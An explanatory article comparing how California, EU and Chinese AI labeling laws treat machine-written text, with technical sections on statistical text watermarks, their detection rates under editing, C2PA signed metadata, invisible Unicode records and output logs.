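# Should AI labeling laws treat text differently from images and audio?

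## How California, the EU and China treat AI-generated text

AI labeling laws require companies that build or use generative AI to mark what their systems produce, so that people, or the software they use, can tell it from human work. China's rules have applied since September 2025, and California's and the European Union's have applied since August 2026. All three cover images, video and audio. The EU and China also cover text, but California does not. Whether it makes sense to leave text out depends mostly on whether text can carry a reliable mark and whether unmarked text does less harm than an unmarked picture or recording.

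The laws differ in the kind of mark they require. A visible label is a notice that a reader, viewer or listener can perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a photo or a line above a chat reply stating that a machine wrote it. A hidden mark is a machine-readable sign that people do not notice. One kind of hidden mark, the watermark, is part of the content itself. In a photo, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. In a chat reply, it is a statistical bias in the choice of words, too slight for a reader to see but measurable by software designed to detect it.

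Signed metadata is information about a file's origin, attached to the file under a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. A photo file can hold a signed record naming the system that generated it, but a chat reply has nowhere to put such a record because it is free-form text, a sequence of characters with no file around it. To attach a record, someone would have to save the reply as containerised text, meaning text inside a structured file such as a PDF or Word document. Anyone who then copied the words out of the file would leave the record behind.

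The terms "provider" and "deployer" matter for who has to act. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system professionally, for example to publish articles. The table gives the law as of December 2026.

| | California (SB 942, as amended) | EU (AI Act, Article 50(2)) | China (labeling Measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
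| Content covered | Image, video, audio and combinations of them | Image, video, audio and text | Text, image, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Who must act | Providers of any generative system open to the public in California | Providers | Providers of the online service, with further duties for platforms and users |
| Kind of mark | Hidden | Hidden | Visible and hidden |
| In force | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 |
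| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, each day counting as a new one | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fine of their own; regulators apply existing laws |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), on 19 September 2024. Its definition of a generative AI system covers systems that produce synthetic content "including text, images, video, and audio", but its duties apply only to images, video and audio. Providers must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a given image, video or audio clip. They must also let users add a visible label (a "manifest disclosure") to those media, and must include a hidden mark (a "latent disclosure") that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A company whose only product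 is a text chatbot therefore falls within the definition but has no content it must mark.

The bill originally covered text. As Senator Josh Becker introduced it in January 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) only stated an intent to help consumers determine whether AI had created "images, audio, video, or text". The draft of 20 March turned that intent into duties, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 16 April, describes. The detection tool and the visible label, which was mandatory at that stage, both applied to text. The imperceptible mark was required only for image, audio, video and "multimedia" content. However, the visible label's criteria included metadata that identified the content as AI-generated, named the tool and gave the date and time. The March draft therefore required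 a machine-readable sign on text, though not a watermark, and did not specify where a chat reply's metadata would be stored.

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, led the opposition, together with the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice. The coalition sent its first letter, TechNet's *SB 942 (Wicks)* (2024), whose title names the wrong legislator, to the Senate committee on 9 April. According to the committee's analysis, the coalition argued that the requirement to watermark text was impossible to meet because there "isn't a program that can watermark text", and asked for the references to text watermarking to be removed.

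This objection is an odd reading of the March draft, because the one clause that plainly called for something like a watermark did not mention text. The objection has more force against the detection tool. A provider that has to tell the public whether its system wrote a given paragraph needs some way of knowing, and a watermark is one way. Another is a searchable store of past outputs, which the committee's survey of methods lists. The objection has hardly any force against the visible label, because adding a line of notice to a chat reply takes no new technology. However, the draft also called for the notice to be hard to remove where feasible, and anyone can delete a line of text.

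In a reply in the same analysis, Becker granted that bad actors can defeat watermarks and detection tools but argued that this was no reason to abandon transparency. The reply did not address text. The civil liberties group Oakland Privacy also criticized the detection tool. It pointed out that existing detectors, the most developed of which were for text, had flagged parts of the United States Constitution as probably machine-written, and it expected them to misjudge people writing in a second language. This objection applies to detectors that guess from style, not to a provider checking for its own watermark, but it gave legislators another reason to be nervous about text.

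The 16 May draft of California Legislature's *CA SB942* still applied both the detection tool and the visible label to text, and the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The bill's treatment of text changed in the Assembly. On 11 June the coalition wrote again, in TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), this time making the weaker claim that watermarking for text was "still in its infancy" and compliance "nearly impossible". It no longer asked for the references to text to be removed. The coalition said it hoped to suggest amendments soon and, for the time being, would prefer plain disclosure to consumers over watermarking.

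A week later, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed a rewrite of the bill. The committee's staff wrote only one relevant sentence on text, noting that standards for watermarking images and video had progressed, but "how text should be watermarked is far less clear".

In the rewritten bill of 20 June, the California Legislature replaced the word "text" with "other digital content" in the provisions on the detection tool and the visible label. It also made the visible label optional for the user. It is doubtful that the new wording excluded text, because the bill's new definition of a generative system listed text as a type of synthetic content, so a chat reply could easily count as "other digital content". The Legislature added the same phrase to the hidden-mark clause, which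 had never covered text. Read literally, the June draft may therefore have widened the duty to mark text. Senator Josh Becker's office evidently did not read it that way, since its press release on the vote, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, refers to labels for images, videos and audio. The Legislature kept "other digital content" in the draft of 3 July.

On 19 August, the California Legislature removed text from the bill for good by replacing "other digital content" throughout with image, video or audio content "or content that is any combination thereof". Five days later, the coalition took a neutral position. TechNet said "recent amendments" and the delayed start date had eased its concerns about technical feasibility.

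The coalition's objection probably helped get text removed from the bill, but the record doesn't prove it. The coalition asked for the removal, legislators made it in two steps, and the opposition ended within a week of the second. Assembly committee staff had meanwhile raised the same technical doubt. But the letters and drafts contain no reason for either deletion, and the committee's summary described its amendments as revising and clarifying the bill. The explanation in the 24 August letter for the coalition's change of position does not mention text. The August amendments also made other changes the industry could have wanted: providers no longer had to show which parts of a work AI had made, the hidden mark had to carry its details only where technically feasible, and the act would not take effect until January 2026.

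Another explanation is that legislators had pictures and recordings in mind from the beginning. The Senate committee's analysis opens with the observation that audio, video and still images "can be powerful evidence of the truth". The Assembly committee's staff described three harms at length: deepfake pornography, a fraud in Hong Kong in which a faked video conference cost a company $25.6 million, and a robocall in President Biden's voice. The staff presented the bill as the first part of a three-step plan: label artificial content, label real content "such as video and audio recordings", and make large platforms display both labels. Text fitted this plan badly because a camera can sign what it records, but nothing comparable certifies that a person typed a paragraph. Nobody in these documents argued that machine-written text is harmless, and the coalition's case was about feasibility alone.

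The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 also left out text. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised provenance records, watermarks or both for AI-generated "audio or visual content", along with tools for checking whether their systems had made a particular piece. The Senate committee reproduced the commitment as evidence that companies already accepted the principle of marking, but the March draft included text and so would have required more than the industry had agreed to eight months before. A competing bill, AB 3211 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have gone further by requiring large platforms to detect and label "inauthentic text content" using signals such as user behaviour, but it did not become law.

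California has since amended the act twice, but neither amendment restored text to its scope. AB 853, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed the act's start to August 2026. It also added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other capture devices from January 2028, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports. These additions follow the three-step plan, and the duty on device makers extends the law's focus on recorded media.

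SB 1000, also Becker's, was still pending when the act took effect in August 2026. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and CalMatters (2026) lists it as Chapter 861 of that year's statutes. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it as strengthening the act, and in some respects it does. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), an alert the law firm Morrison Foerster published the day after the signing, SB 1000 took effect immediately and extended the act to small providers by removing the threshold of one million monthly users. It also abolished the duty to offer a visible label. The hidden mark is still required, but only for images, video and audio.

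The reasons for abolishing the visible label also apply to text. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker argues that visible labels lead people to infer that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, and that either inference can be wrong. TechNet, by then a conditional supporter of the bill, called the visible-label requirement unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to losing the label, which it considered the quickest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The loss is larger for text than for photos, because a visible label is the only mark a chat reply can carry without technical difficulty. The same analysis repeats, almost word for word, the 2024 sentence about text watermarking being far less clear, so the committee's staff had apparently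 not reopened the question in two years.

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 for new systems and since 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before August 2.

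Recital 133, the part of the preamble that explains the duty, justifies marking text on the same grounds as marking other synthetic content. It cites the volume of such content, the difficulty people have in telling it from human work, and the risks of misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. All of these risks can arise in writing, so by this reasoning an exemption for text would need its own justification. The technical concern that led California's legislators to remove text from their bill appears in the recital as a qualification. Marks must be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers should take into account the limits of each type of content. The recital leaves the choice of method open, listing watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints, alone or in combination, so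 a provider that cannot watermark a short reply is not exempt for that reason alone.

California's legislators knew of this approach. The Senate committee's April 2024 analysis reprinted most of the recital a few pages before the coalition's claim that marking text was impossible.

The EU duty has exceptions that matter more for text than for pictures. It does not cover systems that assist with standard editing or that leave the user's input and its meaning substantially unaltered, so a grammar checker is normally exempt. The Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance, adds a threshold of 200 tokens for text (a token is the unit in which a language model writes, usually a word or part of one). Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to add visible labels, and it applies to a smaller share of text than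 of deepfakes.

In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three academics who chaired the Code's working group on marking say that California's act was instrumental in shaping their rules and that the two sets are aligned. This is plausible for images, video and audio, but it cannot be true for text because California has no rule on text.

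### China

Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They require visible ("explicit") and hidden ("implicit") labels, and list text first among the media they cover.

A text label must appear at the beginning or end of the text, or at a suitable point in the middle. Alternatively, the provider may show a conspicuous notice in the chat interface or around the text. Under the standard, the label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised", and it may be a small corner mark. A notice that exists only in the interface would be lost when a user took the text elsewhere. The Measures partly address this by requiring providers that let people download,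 copy or export content to ensure that the resulting file contains a visible label.

China requires visible labels only for services that an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, identified as likely to confuse the public. For text, these are services that simulate a person to generate or edit writing, such as chatbots and writing tools. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if its terms make clear that the user then bears the labeling duty and it keeps a log of the request for at least six months.

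The hidden mark goes in the file's metadata and must record that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The standard puts this information in a field called "AIGC", which has places for the producer, the platform that later distributes the file, and each one's reference number. The field also reserves space where a company may store data protecting the record's integrity, so signing is possible but optional. The Measures encourage watermarks in every medium but do not require them, so China can cover text without settling whether text can hold a watermark. A PDF gets metadata, while a bare chat reply has no file to hold it and depends on the visible label.

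In its published explanation, the Cyberspace Administration gave reasons much like the EU's. It said that AI tools had made it easy to produce large amounts of text, pictures, audio and video, and that misuse and the spread of false information had followed. It said labels would help users recognise AI-generated content and would establish who was responsible for marking it at each stage from generation to distribution. The agency listed text alongside the other media and gave no separate reason for labelling it.

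### Three positions

India and South Korea also treat text differently from images and audio. India's rules on synthetic content, amended in February 2026, define it as audio, visual or audio-visual information, which excludes plain text. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels on generative AI output, including text, but has a stricter requirement for clear notice on realistic synthetic sound, images and video.

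California and India exempt text. The TechNet coalition argued for this in 2024 on technical grounds, and the White House commitments had already left text out. China comes closest to treating all media alike, since it requires a visible label on both a chatbot's reply and a generated photo, and metadata too wherever there is a file. The EU and South Korea cover text under lighter rules. The EU adjusts its requirements to each type of content, and South Korea reserves its stricter duty for deepfakes. California's own draft of March 2024 also took a lighter approach to text, requiring a visible label but no watermark. A legislator can support lighter rules for text while accepting that it is harder to mark than a photo, and even that it deceives fewer people, as long as neither point is strong enough to justify exempting text altogether.

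## Is text too short or too easily edited to watermark?

The technical argument for exempting text is that writing has little room for a hidden mark. A photo has millions of pixels to adjust, whereas a 150-word chat reply has only about 200 tokens. Changing any token visibly changes the text, and some tokens have no substitute. For example, an answer that names the capital of France has to contain "Paris". People also reword text far more readily than they redraw a picture.

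Watermarking text is harder than watermarking images or audio, and short passages and paraphrasing are among the main obstacles, according to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission. But the TechNet coalition made a much stronger claim when it told California's legislators in 2024 that no program could watermark text.

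### How a statistical watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. A watermark tilts the draw. Many later methods build on a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, which works as follows:

1. Before each draw, the provider's software combines a secret key with the preceding few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The split changes with the context and looks random to anyone without the key.
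2. The software makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The model can still pick a red one where the sentence needs it.
3. A detector with the same key later rebuilds the split at each position in a text and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt.

Someone who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector's score measures how far the count exceeds chance:

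z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In unmarked text, the expected green count is γT, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green count, which measures how much it varies by chance. In Puccetti's example, 72 of 100 tokens in a marked passage are green. With γ = 0.5, z is 4.4, above the study's threshold of 4. An unmarked passage with 51 green tokens out of 91 has a z of 1.15.

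A provider that wants to disturb the writing less will use a weaker tilt. If γ is 0.5 and 60% of the tokens in marked text are green, the average score is about 1.4 at 50 tokens, 2.8 at 200, 4 at 400 and 5.7 at 800, so about half of marked texts of 400 tokens would miss a threshold of 4. The table gives the share of marked texts that a detector would catch under these assumptions, first with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts (z of about 2.3) and then with the stricter threshold of 4.

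| Length of text | Average z | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.4 | 18% | under 1% |
| 200 tokens | 2.8 | 70% | 12% |
| 400 tokens | 4.0 | 96% | 50% |
| 800 tokens | 5.7 | nearly all | 95% |

Editing weakens the watermark. If a person's edits lower the share of green tokens to 55%, the average score reaches 4 only at 1,600 tokens, four times the earlier length. At 400 tokens, the more lenient detector would detect 37% of texts instead of 96%.

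The lenient threshold, with its 1% false positive rate, would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million human-written essays as AI-generated. If the detector also checked 100,000 watermarked essays and caught 80% of them, one in nine of its flags would be wrong. The threshold of 4 would wrongly flag only about 32 of the million, but it needs much longer texts. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic might want fewer than one false positive in a million, which in this example would raise the required length to about 565 tokens.

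Newer methods try to disturb the model's writing less. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament among them. With three secret lists, for example, the first cuts eight candidates to four, the second leaves two, and the third picks the winner. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Google tried it on about 20 million live Gemini responses. The rate of thumbs-up ratings changed by 0.01%, and latency rose by 0.57%. This is good evidence that a provider can watermark text at scale without annoying its users, but the comparison did not measure detection.

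OpenAI's method, textGrain, also works on the random draw that picks each word. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained it using the example of a weather report in an interview published in *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the day "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a detector that knows the key in use can look for the shift. The method also limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up.

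### Facts, formulas and code

All of these schemes work only where the model could plausibly write more than one word. In Hamamoto's example, the word after "Barack" is almost certainly "Obama". The model will write it whether it is green or red, so it provides no evidence of a watermark. Even a long text can therefore be hard to mark if it consists mostly of names, quotations, figures or formulas. OpenAI reports "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology.

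Programming languages are stricter still, because a misplaced token can stop a program from running. Puccetti describes methods that mark code only where the programmer has some freedom, such as in comments and variable names. This protects the program but leaves fewer tokens to count. Hamamoto reports that *Mark My Words* (2025), a benchmark by Piet and colleagues, found watermarks harder to detect in code than in prose.

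The objection about fixed wording therefore applies to some kinds of text, but not to essays, news articles or product reviews, where a writer chooses among many phrasings. It is also somewhat weaker for very short answers. Puccetti points out that texts under about 30 to 50 words often appear in identical form in many places, so it can be unclear what calling one of them AI-generated would mean.

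### How often detection works

Puccetti tested six watermarks on two small open models, OPT 1.3B and Llama 3.1 8B. People wrote half of the test texts and the models wrote the other half. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, the detectors caught 96% to 100% of the marked texts at 200 tokens and 83% to 96% at 50 tokens. These results are much better than those in the worked example, and they rule out any general claim that short text cannot hold a watermark. Puccetti presents them as illustrations and warns that they do not predict performance in every setting.

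OpenAI's results are more modest. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. These figures are close to the 70% and 96% in the table, so a tilt of 60% is probably realistic for a commercial watermark.

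The two sets of results differ even more on edited text. When Puccetti replaced half of the words with synonyms, the six detectors still caught between 48% and 99.5% of texts. In OpenAI's test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

The most likely explanation is that the watermarks differ in strength. Some methods in the Commission's study shift the model's probabilities, while OpenAI limits how much its watermark may restrict the model's choice of words. The tested models may also matter, because a small model is less sure of its next word than a frontier model, which leaves more room for a watermark. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's watermark is fragile partly because of a design decision. A provider can make its watermark sturdier if it accepts more interference with the text.

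Another cause is that the split depends on the preceding tokens, so when someone replaces a word, the detector also rebuilds the wrong split for the next few positions. Modest editing can therefore do more damage than the number of changed words suggests. With a window of four tokens, randomly replacing a tenth of the words leaves only 59% of positions with both their original word and their original context. Replacing a quarter leaves 24%.

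A provider can avoid the problem by using the same split everywhere, as a method called Unigram does. In the Commission's study, Unigram did best on edited text, with detection rates of 99.5% on one model and 89.5% on the other. But outsiders can work out a fixed split more easily, which lets them forge the mark. Puccetti identifies a related risk with any watermark that survives editing, which is that a person can alter a few words to make a text offensive or false, and the mark will still attribute it to the provider. According to the study, no current method produces a mark that is both hard to remove and hard to forge.

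Findings conflict on whether watermarks survive paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that paraphrased text often keeps stretches of the original long enough to hold the watermark. In *Mark My Words*, paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, an older model, defeated even the best scheme more than 60% of the time. The first result is more relevant to polishing a draft, and the second to having another system rewrite the whole text. Translation is harder for a watermark to survive than paraphrasing because it replaces nearly every token. XSIR, a method designed to survive translation, had the lowest scores in the Commission's synonym test, at 48% and 55.5%.

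A recent result suggests that detectors can still improve. The French developer Mistral published a new watermark and detector on 2 December 2026, and its paper *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that false positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag 1,000 of the million human essays instead of 10,000.

### Pictures and recordings also lose their marks

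Images and audio would also fail a requirement that marks survive every edit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that no single marking technique is currently good enough for images, audio or video, so it asks for both signed metadata and a watermark. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker, and their argument is not specific to text. Puccetti reports that a later experimental study found text watermarks held up better against this attack than the theorem implies.

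Watermark failure rates for text, images and audio cannot be compared directly, because replacing a tenth of the words in an essay has no equivalent in a photo. It is fairer to compare how well watermarks survive what people ordinarily do to each medium. People crop, compress and screenshot pictures. The most common thing they do with text is copy and paste it, which leaves a watermark intact. But they also routinely shorten, correct and translate text, which can unintentionally erase the watermark.

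OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio for its marks through a public web tool, but keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", Rijo reports. This suggests that text is harder to mark reliably than images or audio, though the difference is one of degree.

All three share a weakness. Providers usually add a text watermark in the software that runs the model, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without that step. Developers can instead train the model to write watermarked text, but Puccetti finds that this gives a weaker signal and needs longer passages. Open image models have the same problem, and no legislature has exempted images because of it.

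### The EU's 200-token rule

Despite these difficulties, the European Commission's Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, though it states that the watermark may be less reliable than one in very long text. Free-form text of this length needs only one layer of marking, whereas containerised text needs two, as images do.

The minimum of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, is reasonable if the purpose is to find likely AI text for closer examination. OpenAI's detector catches about four-fifths of unedited psychology passages at that length. The minimum is much too low for near-certainty, because the detection threshold of 4 in the worked example catches only 12% of 200-token texts. The rule also excludes most social media comments, text messages and short reviews, even if a system produces many of them.

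The Code deals with unreliable results by letting providers restrict who sees them. A provider must normally offer its detector to anyone who may come across the content, but for watermarks in free-form text, it may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The restriction may last only until better detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

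This is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it means that someone who receives a suspicious letter has to find an expert to check it. For text, the EU's hidden mark therefore currently helps investigators more than it informs the public.

Experts face a further difficulty because each provider has its own key and detector. If a fact-checker ran a human-written article through five detectors, each with an independent 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 5%. Puccetti proposes a central service that would pass a text to every participating provider. People wouldn't have to check with each provider themselves, but the service would still need stricter thresholds to keep the combined error rate down.

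### From one provider to several

In November 2025, a survey of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited only Google with a text watermark. Google had added SynthID-Text to Gemini in 2024. The EU's deadlines changed the situation within months of the survey.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. OpenAI was then still concentrating on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, including when customers use its models through other companies' cloud services. The mark does not encode the customer's identity or the prompt (InfoQ, 2026). By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including models from before August, which were subject to the 2 December deadline.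 Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model selects tokens. The detector is in private preview for eligible organisations.

OpenAI followed on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the mark is off by default, but business customers who build on its models can switch it on in any country. On 6 November, Hamamoto could not yet confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

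OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had already developed a text watermark. Later that year, it said it was holding the watermark back because the mark was too easy to defeat and might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

The TechNet coalition's April 2024 claim was wrong when it was made, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published a working method the year before. The coalition's later claim that the technology was "still in its infancy" was fairer, since Google's *Nature* paper appeared only in October 2024, two months after California's legislators removed text from their bill. But when the Assembly committee's staff repeated their doubts in 2026, Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for more than a year.

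It is still uncertain how well the marks now in use survive ordinary editing. OpenAI's figures come from its own tests, and its detector does badly once someone has changed a quarter of the words. Anthropic warns that its mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation, but gives no detection or false positive rates. The Code guarantees independent researchers, among others, access to the detectors, so they can measure both rates.

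## Signed provenance records and stored logs as alternatives for text

A law could cover some text without relying on watermarks by requiring providers to attach signed metadata to every PDF or Word document their systems produce, as they already do for photos. Text outside a file is harder to cover. A provider can add a signed record made of invisible characters, but the record no longer matches the text once anyone edits it. A provider can also log everything its system writes, but this considerably reduces users' privacy.

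### How a C2PA record works

Suppose a charity's press officer asks a chatbot for a paragraph about a flood appeal and exports the reply as a PDF. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification from C2PA (2026), the provider's software would build the record as follows:

1. It writes a series of statements about the file, called assertions. One can state that an AI system generated the content, and others can name the software or list edits.
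2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the record. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing one letter of the paragraph would produce a completely different code. The hash becomes another assertion and ties the record to this particular file.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the PDF, with a certificate that identifies the signer.

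A donor who receives the PDF can check it without the private key. The donor's software verifies the signature with the matching public key, checks that an authority on a trust list issued the certificate, and recalculates the hash. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the file since it was signed. This open checking is an advantage over text watermarks, because the EU Code lets providers reserve watermark detectors for experts. According to the European Commission, signed metadata was the only kind of mark with established standards for checking across providers when the Code was published.

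*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, compares signing to notarisation. A valid signature shows that the signer attached the statements in a provenance record to a particular file, but the signer may be mistaken or lying.

If the press officer edits the PDF in a program that supports C2PA, the program keeps the first record and adds a second describing the change, so readers can still trace the paragraph to the chatbot. A program without C2PA support may leave the old record with a hash that no longer matches the file. The donor can then tell that the file has changed, but not whether someone corrected a comma or replaced the charity's bank details.

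A PDF stripped of its provenance record shows no sign that it ever had one. C2PA lets providers keep a copy of the record in a searchable repository, where software can find it using a fingerprint of the content or an identifier in a watermark. C2PA also suggests repositories for formats that cannot hold a record, including text. But a watermark must carry an identifier to point to a record, and NIST found that most proposed text watermarks carried no information beyond their own presence.

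### From a PDF to an email

If the press officer then copies the paragraph from the PDF into an email to donors, the email contains only the characters. The record stays in the PDF, where it is still valid, but the donors never see it.

Pictures can lose their provenance records too. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a Brookings Institution guide, points out that a screenshot leaves the provenance information behind, just as copying text does. Social media platforms also often strip metadata from uploads. But people usually share a photo by sending the file, whereas copying words out of a file is a normal way to use a draft. Signed metadata therefore suits finished documents, such as contracts and reports, much better than chat replies.

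In the EU Code, the European Commission asks providers to sign and time-stamp metadata, in addition to watermarking, whenever their systems generate or export content in a format that can hold metadata. It exempts free-form text from the metadata requirement, saying that such text "cannot transport metadata".

The same paragraph can therefore fall under different rules depending on its format. A paragraph shorter than 200 tokens needs no hidden mark in the chat window, but it needs signed metadata once the user exports it to Word. The boundary is less clear on the web, because the Code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of containerised text and the text shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

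A legislature that distrusts text watermarks could adopt only the metadata requirement. That requirement would cover AI-written reports and invoices, and providers already attach metadata to images. But it would miss most of the text people read in emails, chats and social media posts, which would need a visible label or some other mark.

### Invisible records in plain text

Free-form text can carry metadata, despite the Commission's statement that it cannot. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added a way to embed a record in unstructured text. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains the method. It is a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", invisible characters that normally select a particular form of the character before them. A byte also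 has 256 possible values, so software can write a record as a string of selectors, one for each byte.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* places this string at the end of the text. Encypher, which sells provenance tools, says the characters survive copying and pasting. It also describes two other methods in version 2.4 of the specification, one for web pages and one for structured text such as source code, where a comment can hold the record or a link to it. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a WritersLogic software library, says developers should use invisible characters only where no other embedding method is feasible.

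Encypher cites no tests for its claim, though it is plausible when someone copies a whole message between programs that preserve unusual characters. Other ordinary handling would defeat the method. Copying only the first half of a message leaves the record behind. The hash will no longer match if someone corrects a typo or copies only the last sentence, even if the record is copied too. Printing or retyping the text removes the record, as does any program that filters out invisible characters. WritersLogic offers an optional check for records that arrive damaged, so its developers evidently expect some damage.

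Length is another problem. A 5,000-byte record would add 5,000 invisible characters to a 150-word paragraph, which has only about 900 visible ones. The combined text would not fit in many web forms or social media posts with a character limit.

An intact record identifies its signer far more reliably than a watermark can, but a watermark can survive excerpting and light editing. The European Commission wants marks to withstand word substitution, paraphrasing and translation as far as technically feasible. An invisible record is therefore a poor replacement for a text watermark, though it could supplement one.

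Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley also object to the method, arguing that it uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's rules. The committee had earlier reviewed a proposal for two control characters that would declare AI involvement, and generally agreed that such characters are a poor solution because they can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley acknowledge that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems. But a Unicode Consortium document from the same year states that variation sequences are "not intended as a general extension mechanism".

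Constable and Hadley also report that Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, planned to argue during the drafting of the EU Code that plain text should be exempt from enforcement of Article 50. The final Code accepts that metadata does not suit plain text but still requires a watermark.

### Logs of what a system has written

A provider can also store its system's outputs and let people check whether a given text is among them. Text suits this method because it takes little space and is easy to search. The European Commission suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for images and audio. Logging does not affect the model's choice of words, and it works for formulas, code and lists of names, which offer few alternative wordings for a watermark to use.

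The simplest way to search a log is for exact matches. The provider could store hashes instead of readable text, which would protect privacy better, but changing one word would prevent a match. Finding a paraphrase requires comparing meaning. Srinivasan reports that this kind of search was more accurate than detectors that guess from style, though perhaps still not reliable enough. It also requires the provider to keep all generated content indefinitely, which retains much more about what users asked the system to write than hashes would.

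Stored logs may include medical letters, legal drafts and private messages. Srinivasan considered logging impractical mainly for this reason. He pointed out that ChatGPT users could opt out of having their content stored for model improvement, and that EU data protection law limits companies to the data they need. Even the tool for searching the logs could leak information. An outsider could submit several versions of a letter, each with a different diagnosis, and see which one the system had written.

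A match also proves only that the system produced the words, not that it composed them. If a user asks a chatbot to recite the Declaration of Independence, the log will contain the Declaration. If a student asks it to correct an essay, the log may contain whole paragraphs the student wrote. A provider could exclude famous documents, but it could not easily separate the student's sentences from the chatbot's.

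The EU Code allows logging only as a supplement, because the Commission considers logging alone insufficient to meet the Act's quality requirements. The Code's privacy rules would also make a log incomplete. Users must be able to control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data, and the provider must delete logged outputs once they have served their purpose. A fraudster could therefore opt out of logging, and could also avoid it by running an open model at home.

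NIST mentioned stored outputs only in a footnote and left the subject to future work, because researchers had not yet extensively studied the method's effectiveness, scalability or privacy implications.

### Signing human writing

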